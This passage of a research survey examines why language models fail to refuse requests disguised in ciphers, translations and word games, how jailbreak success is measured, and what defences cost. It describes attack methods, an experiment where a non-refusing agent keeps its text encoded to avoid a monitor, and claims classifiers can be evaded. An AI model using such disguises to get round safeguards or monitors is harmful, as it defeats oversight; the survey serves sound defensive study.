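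At the gate's layer, the enciphered prompts looked harmless. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the level for harmless prompts only in later layers, too late to affect the gate. To check that the gate mattered, Frank took its activation from the plain-text version of each prompt and inserted it while the model processed the enciphered version. An automated count found 58 refusals in 120 replies, up from none. The same test produced no refusals in Qwen3 8B, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 prompts in plain text.

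This suggests that a model may work out a hidden meaning only after the point where refusal normally begins. Such a delay would be a kind of overload, in which decoding uses up layers, but it would also fit mismatched generalisation, since the gate may have learned to respond only to plain text. Frank leaves open whether the later signal reflects understanding of the request or just the processing of a cipher. In most replies to the enciphered prompts, the models tried to decode the text or solve a puzzle, so the experiment explains missing refusals better than successful jailbreaks. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar delay for substituted words, which take on their hidden meaning only in later layers.

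Translating a request can make refusal fail at a different point. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models on 385 harmful requests and matching harmless ones in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of translated harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, but over 70% in the groups with less. For languages with a middling amount, such as Turkish and Hindi, probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model represented the harm, but too weakly in the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, two of the languages with the least data, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers.

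Changing the script had a separate effect. When the researchers wrote Hindi in Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 99% of the harmful requests, compared with 15% for Hindi in its usual script. They attribute this to the model losing the signal that a request is harmful before that signal could reach the refusal mechanism.

A probe shows that information is available in a model but not whether the model uses it, and some of what the probe detects may be wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harmfulness probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its own probe-based explanation after finding that the probe had learned to recognise individual prompts. Frank's evidence is stronger on whether the model uses the information, because inserting the gate's activation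 changed Phi-4-mini's behaviour.

### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. Otherwise, an attacker can use any ability the model has and they lack. Wei and colleagues also expected that even skilled labellers might struggle to judge heavily disguised text without help.

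A disguised request works only if the model can decode it, so greater ability can create gaps in safety training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left ROT13 out of its results because none of the open models it tested could decode it. A more capable model can follow instructions in ROT13, so its safety training has to cover that form of text too.

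The ability to read ciphers can also help close the gap, because a model cannot recognise harm in a message it cannot read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes performed near chance on five ciphers that Llama 3.1 could not interpret. After fine-tuning taught the model the ciphers, the researchers could use the same probes without retraining them, so learning to read a cipher may make harm easier to detect. However, probes do not always transfer completely. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers and improved as the researchers added more cipher families to its training.

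Huang and colleagues tested parity directly by adding guards to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each guard was an existing model instructed to look for unsafe content in the whole conversation, including the examples that taught the code. Without a guard, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests within six attempts.

| Guard model | Change in attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
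| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | None |

Claude 3 Haiku stopped the attack only by blocking almost everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked nothing harmless but missed most of the attacks, even though it was as capable as the model it guarded. This is some evidence against the overload explanation, because the guard did not have to compose an answer or translate one into code. However, it did have to decode the conversation, which may still have overloaded it to some extent.

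A safeguard must be able to decode a disguised request and be trained to respond to its meaning. Written reasoning may help with the second requirement. If a model writes out the decoded request before answering, it processes the request again as plain text through every layer, including those where refusal normally begins. This plain text resembles the text used in the model's existing safety training.

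### Which explanation fits which disguise

No single explanation covers all the methods, and the evidence is stronger for some pairings than for others.

| Method | Best-fitting explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public codes, such as Base64 | Mismatched generalisation | GPT-4 read Base64 easily but answered many harmful requests in it |
| Invented alphabets | Mismatched generalisation, perhaps with overload or late recognition | The refusal signal was weak at Frank's gate |
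| Translation | Mismatched generalisation | Refusals fell in languages with less training data |
| Substituted words and riddles | Preference-data argument about questions | Hiding a few revealing words was often enough |
| Unrelated tasks | Preference-data argument about answers | They helped even when the hidden word stayed the same |
| Role games | Competing objectives | DAN left the harmfulness signal active |

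Li and colleagues found that splitting a sentence into phrases made refusals less likely even when the words stayed the same, which the preference-data argument does not easily explain.

SelfCipher is hard to place in the table. GPT-4 had nothing to decode, so overload cannot explain the result. The role and the unsafe examples gave the model instructions to follow and a pattern to continue, which suggests competing objectives. But the effect also depended on the prompt mentioning a code, which points towards mismatched generalisation.

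## How success is counted and what the answers are worth

Two researchers can send the same disguised requests to the same model and report very different success rates if they use different judges or allow different numbers of attempts. A success rate also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model can agree to help but misread part of the cipher and give instructions that would not work.

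### When anything but a refusal counts

The simplest judge is a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It misses refusals that are worded differently. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for an advertisement and instead warned parents about a dangerous household product. The reply contained no standard refusal phrase, so a judge of this kind counted it as a jailbreak.

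Disguised requests make it harder to count successes by searching for refusal phrases, because many replies to them are neither refusals nor answers. When Wei and colleagues tested ROT13 on Claude v1.3, 3% of replies were successes and 91% were unclear. A search for refusal phrases could have counted both groups as successes, giving a rate as high as 94%.

The seven-model study *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* first used a judge that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. The listed phrases had straight apostrophes, but two of the Llama models produced curly ones, and as a result at least 80 of the 472 recorded successes were actually refusals. Many of the other recorded successes were long, confused attempts to decode the request.

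These errors made Llama 3.1 8B look more than twice as vulnerable as the older Llama 3 8B, with success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 49 of the missed refusals, and removing those alone would lower its rate to about 21%. A second judge, a language model that assessed the content of each reply, gave rates of 18.4% and 17.2%, respectively. The researchers withdrew any claim that the newer model was less safe.

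The second judge, Phi-4, labelled replies as harmful, partly harmful, refusals or confused, and the study counts the first two as successes. Disguised requests had the highest success rate of any type of attack, but Phi-4 rated only 7.1% of the replies to them as fully harmful. Phi-4 was one of the seven models under test, so it also judged its own replies. The researchers have not yet validated its labels against human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

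### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many published success rates were too high because they counted any reply that was not a refusal. For example, Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

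Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and a judge that scores how useful each reply is. A language model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the final score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with ratings of 2 for specific and 4 for convincing has rescaled values of 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest rating for both qualities.

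To test the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models. They compared the scores from several automated judges with the median human score, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely the judges agreed with the people when ranking the jailbreaks by their effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

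| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search overestimated the success of jailbreaks by almost half the scoring scale and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. The moderation tool underestimated their success, because such tools detect harmful language and can miss harmful answers written in neutral terms.

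StrongREJECT matches human labels fairly well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, and StrongREJECT came second on both, matching the labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of replies. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%. Its creators had also built one of the two sets, but it led on the other as well.

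A judge can agree with human labels on most replies and still count many failures as successes. In the second set, people labelled only 73 of 330 replies as successful, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench agreed with them on 85.5% of replies, but more than a third of the replies it marked as successful were failures.

### How judge errors change a success rate

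The choice of judge model can matter as much as the judge's instructions. When Davis and colleagues changed the model but kept the instructions the same, the measured success rate of one optimised-suffix attack went from 6% to 88%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a study of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two recent guard models acting as judges differed by about 30% on the same target models.

Davis and colleagues reduced their spread from 82 percentage points to 12 by reversing the judge's task. A model reads only the reply and reconstructs the request it would answer. A second call to the model writes five similar requests, and a third compares the reconstruction with each of them and decides which, if either, matches the original. The attack counts as successful only if the reconstruction is chosen in most of the comparisons. This method suits disguised requests because the judge never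 sees the cipher or the game, but it misses harmful answers that are too incomplete to reveal the question.

A judge can also miss a harmful answer because of how the answer is written. If a model replies in Base64, a judge that cannot decode the reply will find nothing harmful in it, so Yuan and colleagues decoded replies before judging them. The Phi-4 judge could miss an answer that came late in a reply because it read only the first 500 characters, which a reply to a word game could fill with syllables and rhymes.

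Automated judges can miss more successful jailbreaks than they falsely report, even when the answers are readable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated judges with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The combination agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of attempts but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Its false-success rate was under 3% for every target model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it was 4.6%.

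Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the combined effect of both errors:

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times too high. Failures counted as successes therefore inflate the measured rate most for models that resist nearly every attack.

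The formula also shows how a judge can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% for both models and the judge judges 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The judge's mistakes can also differ between jailbreaks, and those that produce odd text may gain most from false successes. The designers of one attack had to remove replies that contained only a marker for unknown text or for the end of a reply, because their judge had flagged them as harmful.

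The choice of test requests can distort a success rate. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection used to test WordGame, ask for essentially the same thing. In another collection, Chouldechova and colleagues found supposedly forbidden questions that no provider would object to, such as how to use dating apps successfully. Answers to these questions raise the success rate even though the model did nothing wrong by giving them.

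### Repeated attempts

A model's replies usually vary from one attempt to the next, so a researcher who tries each request several times will record more successes. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It therefore succeeds at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. For the same attack on the same model, one paper could report 10% because it counts single attempts, and another could report 88% because it counts any success in 20.

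Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one jailbreak method far more attempts than another. A method that varied a model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89% with 392 replies to each request, while the optimised suffixes of GCG had a success rate of 31% with one reply. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

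They also tested repetition without a jailbreak by sending Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests from an earlier comparison of attacks. They sampled 50 replies to each request, with settings that made the replies very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though with a slightly different judge. The 83% exaggerates the danger because some of those requests were among the harmless ones, but a jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should at least do better than repeating the plain request as many times.

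The formula can't convert a published first-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts, because some requests are much harder than others. If one request in ten always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate would be 10% after either one attempt or 20. Real results fall between that case and one where every attempt is independent and has an equal chance. *MetaCipher*'s measured rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 35% after one attempt to 60% after ten, while independent attempts with equal chances would have raised it to about 99%.

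### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer less accurately than it would answer a permitted question. The jailbreak tax expresses this loss as a share of the model's ordinary accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (ordinary accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ ordinary accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 quiz questions correctly, and a developer then trains it to refuse the quiz. A jailbreak gets it to answer 50 of the questions, 30 of them correctly. The success rate is 50%. The jailbroken accuracy, which counts only the questions the model answered, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Accuracy has fallen 20 percentage points from the original 80%, so the tax is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A model that fell from 40% to 20% would also lose 20 points, but its tax would be 50%.

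Souly and colleagues had already found signs that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for a model without safety training and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Both models would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to cause the largest drops.

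In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and measured the tax on models that did refuse. Harmful answers are hard to grade, since even an expert may not know whether the instructions would work. The researchers therefore used system prompts or fine-tuning to make models refuse school mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, for which they knew the right answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, so that the model's own safety training caused the refusals. They also reworded the problems with harmless but unusual subjects, such as mythical creatures, to check that the change of subject wasn't confusing the model.

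Eight jailbreaks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, up to 92% in mathematics. On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, removed 91% of the accuracy on school mathematics. Filling the prompt with many examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only a little. Cancelling the refusal instruction in the system prompt did not reduce it at all, which shows that the refusals had not damaged the model's abilities. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any jailbreak was 26%.

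A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, the loss of accuracy it caused. The tax was no higher on harder mathematics problems, and it was about as large on Llama 3.1 405B as on the smaller models. None of the eight methods used a cipher, though the closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which made Llama 3.1 70B lose more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest problems.

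### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues measured the tax on newer models and reached a different conclusion about model ability. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each combination, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They chose the ordinary accuracy, measured without a jailbreak, in the same way.

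The jailbreaks lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, a relative loss of 33.1%. Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost an average of 7.1 points, a relative loss of 7.7%. The table gives each model's accuracy on plain questions and its average accuracy under the jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Relative loss |
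|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |

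Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%. The questions in that test are long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each, far more than in the other tests. Across all the tests, jailbreaks that added more tokens generally caused larger losses.

Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions, though Sonnet 4.5 was released only months earlier. For someone seeking dangerous help, that matters more than the share of accuracy Opus 4.6 lost to the jailbreak.

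Decoding ability explains much of the difference between models. Haiku 4.5 often failed to read the ciphers, which would explain why it lost about a third of its accuracy on every test. A few ciphers greatly reduced accuracy for all the models, but for Sonnet 4 and stronger models, most jailbreaks without a cipher reduced it by less than 10%.

Once a model can decode the question, the loss in accuracy seems to depend on how much reasoning the answer needs. Zhu and colleagues estimated this by measuring how much a model's score on plain questions improved when it could reason before answering. The improvement was about 1 point on WMDP, which mainly tests knowledge, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. On average, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of the models' accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. This pattern fits the overload explanation, but the researchers did not test the cause. The evidence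 for a trend is also limited, because there were only five tests and they also differed in subject and length.

Performance may drop more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating to other agents. The researchers told it to keep all its text encoded, since a monitor could flag anything in plain text, and decoded its final answers before grading them. Its average score fell by 40% across nine jailbreaks. The agent often slipped back into plain text, so the experiment does not show how well it would have done if it had kept everything encoded.

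Nikolić and colleagues may have reached a different result because they used different jailbreaks. In PAIR and a related method, another model rewrites each question and can lose or change a detail that no target model, however capable, could recover. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged in some tests, but it may not always have done so. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which usually preserve the whole question for any model able to read it. The two studies also used mostly different model families, and the Llama models may have differed less in the relevant abilities.

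Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the jailbreak tax in a frontier model's safety case to argue that jailbroken answers are too poor to be dangerous, unless the developer has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The researchers also found that Anthropic's deployed classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks, but that a well-resourced attacker could evade them with almost no loss of accuracy.

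The study covers only Claude models, and it assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Losses on harmful questions could be larger, because a jailbroken model might omit details that it would give in a biology quiz. They could also be smaller, because a real harmful task might need less reasoning than the hardest test questions.

### Harmless problems in disguise

Ordinary reasoning tests can separate how hard a disguised question is to read from whether a model will answer it. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote reasoning problems, changing the wording but, in principle, not the answer. Their LogiQAte collection has 1,108 questions on logic, family relations, number series and directions. A directions problem might gain a detour of two kilometres east and later two kilometres west, which cancel out. The number series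 replace numbers with planet names, sums of character codes or hashes, which are strings computed from the original text by a standard function.

The table gives accuracy before and after rewriting, without worked examples in the prompt. For family relations, it uses the harder of two rewrites.

| Problem | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98% → 56% | 92% → 68% | 82% → 69% |
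| Family relations | 52% → 45% | 69% → 41% | 49% → 21% |
| Number series | 77% → 60% | 60% → 57% | 28% → 6% |
| Directions | 64% → 44% | 62% → 45% | 29% → 17% |

The average relative loss was 27.0% for GPT-5, 21.4% for o4-mini and 47.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran without its reasoning mode. Two students scored up to 99% on average on both versions. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface patterns and do not really understand the problems.

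Some of the rewrites are not equivalent to the originals, which weakens that conclusion. One example in the paper replaces "father" with "grandfather's only son", but if the grandfather is on the mother's side, his only son is an uncle. Another replaces "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", who could instead be the husband of a wife's sister. A model might lose marks for noticing the ambiguity. The rewrites also add reasoning steps, whereas a question written in cipher is unchanged once the model has decoded it. The losses on LogiQAte are therefore better evidence about riddles and indirect clues than about Base64.

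*CipherBank* tests decoding more directly, with 2,358 problems in nine ciphers, some classical and some invented. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did better than ordinary chat models but still had significant gaps. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger in which models reasoned poorly when they had to write out their reasoning in a cipher, even if they could translate that cipher accurately.

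A correct answer does not prove that a model decoded the whole question, since the readable parts may be enough to answer it. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) addresses this by replacing words in ordinary tasks in two ways. In the reversible version, each word always has the same substitute, so a model can work out the code from examples. In the other, the substitution is irreversible, so there is no code to find. Six models did better on the reversible version across four datasets, which suggests that they were decoding to some extent. The difference was small, so much of their performance must have come from other clues.

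## Defences and their costs

A developer can try to stop a disguised request before it reaches the model, while the model works on it, or when the model replies. Every method has drawbacks, such as needing more computing, making users wait longer, or blocking harmless requests.

### Training on encoded examples

The most direct remedy for mismatched generalisation is to include disguised requests in safety training. The developer takes harmful requests that already have refusals, rewrites them in Base64, Morse code or another language, and trains the model to refuse those versions too. The training data must also include harmless requests in the same disguises, or the model may learn to refuse any disguised request. The method adds no computation when someone uses the model, because it doesn't require an extra check.

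*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, describes early work by two groups that translated safety examples into languages with little training text and fine-tuned a model on the results. The survey notes that good safety data is hard to obtain in many languages. Such data is easier to produce for encodings, since a short program can convert any existing example into Base64 without a mistake.

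Peng and colleagues found that training a model to refuse one language game had almost no effect on how it handled the others. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025) reports more generally that models trained to refuse harmful requests struggle with kinds of attack that were not in the training data, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the harm.

Training on many disguises at once may work better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guard models at Anthropic on text that they had translated, paraphrased or put into known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. At the same false-alarm rate, the guards generally detected more harmful text as the number of transformations grew. This result applies to guard models, and a chat model, which also has to answer questions, might not improve in the same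 way.

### Reasoning about the rules first

Ordinary safety training shows a model which answers its developer prefers and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and save its reasoning and answers. Discard the poor ones, and delete the rules from the saved prompts.
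3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from another model that has access to the rules.

A model trained this way tends to write out what a disguised request means before answering or refusing. In OpenAI's example, a user sent o1 a request in ROT13 and told it not to print the decoded message. The model decoded the text in its reasoning, identified it as a request for help hiding from the police, compared it with the policy and refused.

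Refusing one request in ROT13, a well-known cipher, does not show that the method works on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o could already decode ROT13, and OpenAI may well have included it in safety training. In its announcement, OpenAI claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but gives no separate result for encodings left out of training. Tests by Chen and colleagues offer some indirect support, since most of the reasoning models resisted their ciphers better than other models did. DeepSeek's R1 was an exception, so reasoning ability is probably not enough without training in what to reason about.

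OpenAI's results may also overstate how well the method works. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks tested were essentially designed for models that do not reason about policy, and he expects attackers to adapt.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning affects the decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity at the start of its reasoning strongly indicates whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often changes little. By then the model has had a chance to understand a plain request, but it may not have decoded any of an enciphered one. If the early leaning usually prevails with ciphers too, a model that begins by treating the message as an innocent puzzle would seldom refuse after solving it. The o1 example shows that a model can refuse after decoding, but not how often this happens.

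How a developer teaches the rules also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compared a fixed list of rules with reasoning from varied example cases. Learning from cases generalised better and led to fewer of these refusals. This matters for encodings because "refuse coded messages" is an easy rule to state and follow, but a model that followed it would refuse everyone with an innocent reason to use a code.

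Reasoning takes time and computation on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. But OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts, which is unusual for a safety measure.

### Recovering the plain text and checking it again

Another approach translates the message for the guard without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues, who named the decode gap in *Blind, Not Weak*, built such a system for models that accept both text and images. The main model first transcribes any text in an image. It then restates the request in plain language, under instructions not to answer it. A guard checks the restatement, and if it finds nothing wrong, the model answers the original message.

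The system works with any existing guard and needs no training, but it adds work for the main model before every answer. Its coverage also depends on the main model decoding the request correctly when asked.

The researchers tested two models and five guards with eleven disguises for requests. Five disguises used text, including Base64 and formal logic, and six hid the request in an image. The largest gain came from giving guards a transcript of the text in the images. Text-only guards blocked none of the image requests without a transcript, and between 67% and 90% with one.

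The rise in false alarms that came with that gain varied greatly between guards. With transcripts, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 9 points more of the harmless ones. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points. Both guards received the same kind of transcript, so the difference came from how readily each one flags text.

Decoding contributed less than one might expect. In one run with WildGuard, Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the text from images:

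| What the guard read | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transcript | 92% | 69% |
| Transcript in other words, not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| Decoded request | 69% | 48% |

Any rewriting lost information. The exact transcripts kept about 80% of the important words in the original requests, and the decoded versions kept about 40%. The researchers therefore had the guard check the undecoded text as well and block the message if either version looked harmful.

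Someone determined to get an answer can try several disguises, so Zhang and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of the eleven worked. Without a guard, 89% of requests succeeded on one model and 94% on the other. With decoding and the strongest guard, the rates were 68% and 70%. The second check lowered the rates to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard and the model. With all but one of the guards, however, it raised the share of harmless requests refused to between 83% and 91%. No combination kept the success rate at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

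Those refusal rates would be lower in everyday use, because the harmless requests came from the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look harmful but are not. Even without a guard, the two models refused about 26% and 60% of these requests. The differences between configurations are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

### Checking the input or the output

The crudest input check does not try to read the message. A perplexity filter measures how badly a language model predicts the text:

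perplexity = exp( −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n* )

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it assigned to the second, and so on up to the *n*th token. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is low for "How do I bake bread?" and high for "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?". The filter removes or blocks text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

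Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, measured what this filter and several other defences cost. They asked GPT-4o to decode harmless texts, harmful requests and the openings of harmful answers, and counted how many it reproduced exactly. The results for the Caesar cipher were:

| Defence | Harmless texts decoded | Harmful requests decoded | Harmful answers decoded |
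|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88% | 73% | 93% |
| Llama Guard on the output | 91% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o checking its own reply | 94% | 10% | 5% |

The perplexity filter reacted to how the symbols looked. It stopped nearly all text in the Caesar cipher, harmless or harmful, but had almost no effect on Morse code, where GPT-4o still decoded 90% of the harmless texts and 86% of the harmful requests.

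Llama Guard made little difference when applied to the input, presumably because it could not decode the cipher. It worked much better on the output, where GPT-4o had already turned the cipher into English. An output guard loses this advantage if the reply is also in cipher.

Maskey and colleagues nevertheless count the low figures for harmful requests as a fault. Decoding a question does not answer it, and a person who receives a scrambled threat has good reason to find out what it says. By this standard, the two output checks should have suppressed the harmful answers but let the decoded questions through. A developer might reasonably accept that loss, since few people need to decode such questions, but it still matters to those who do.

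### What false alarms add up to

In their guard test, Huang and colleagues used 100 harmless requests in the same invented code as the attacks, so the results give some idea of how often guards raise false alarms on encoded text. The GPT-4o mini guard flagged 12% of the harmless requests and cut the attack's success rate by only 9 percentage points. The Claude 3 Haiku guard flagged 96%. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet guard flagged none and cut the success rate by 10 points, but each exchange needed three calls to the model instead of one, which tripled the cost.

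Suppose a service receives 10,000 encoded requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. A guard with a 12% false-alarm rate flags

9,900 × 0.12 = 1,188

harmless requests. Even if it also caught every harmful one, only 100 of its 1,288 flags would be correct, or about 8%. A person reviewing the flags would have to read about twelve innocent messages to find each harmful one. At Haiku's rate, the guard would flag 9,504 harmless requests.

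A sample of 100 leaves these rates uncertain. A guard that flagged 12 out of 100 could have a true rate from about 7% to 20%, or roughly 700 to 2,000 false alarms among the 9,900. A guard that flagged none could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 300 false alarms.

### Guards trained for the task

The guards in that test were general-purpose models. Anthropic instead trains guards specifically to detect jailbreaks, and limits them to a few severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. It calls them "Constitutional Classifiers" because the work starts with a constitution, a written list of rules describing forbidden and permitted subjects. The rules might forbid instructions for obtaining restricted chemicals but permit school chemistry.

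A language model without safety training writes many example questions and answers for each rule. The developers rewrite these examples in other languages, styles and jailbreak formats, and another model invents further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues used the result to train two guards:

- The input guard reads the prompt. Besides harmful requests, it learns to block attempts to set up a coded conversation or to make the reply unintelligible to anyone who has not seen the prompt.
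- The output guard reads only the reply. It updates its estimate of harm at every token and can stop the reply partway through.

Anthropic first invited 405 people to test a strict prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a public service.

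A later version used smaller guards and a longer list of permitted subjects. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built with methods and transformations absent from the guards' training. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model with safety training alone. This suggests that broad training can help guards catch some disguises they were not trained on, but the figure covers many kinds of jailbreak and does not isolate performance on unfamiliar ciphers.

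The guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, where harmless and harmful requests share a vocabulary.

### Reading the whole exchange

Separate guards on the input and the output can each miss a disguised exchange, because its meaning is clear only from the prompt and reply together. In the earlier example, "paint" meant "bake" and "clouds" meant "bread". The output guard would have only advice on painting clouds to check, while the input guard would have two odd definitions and a question, but not the model's response.

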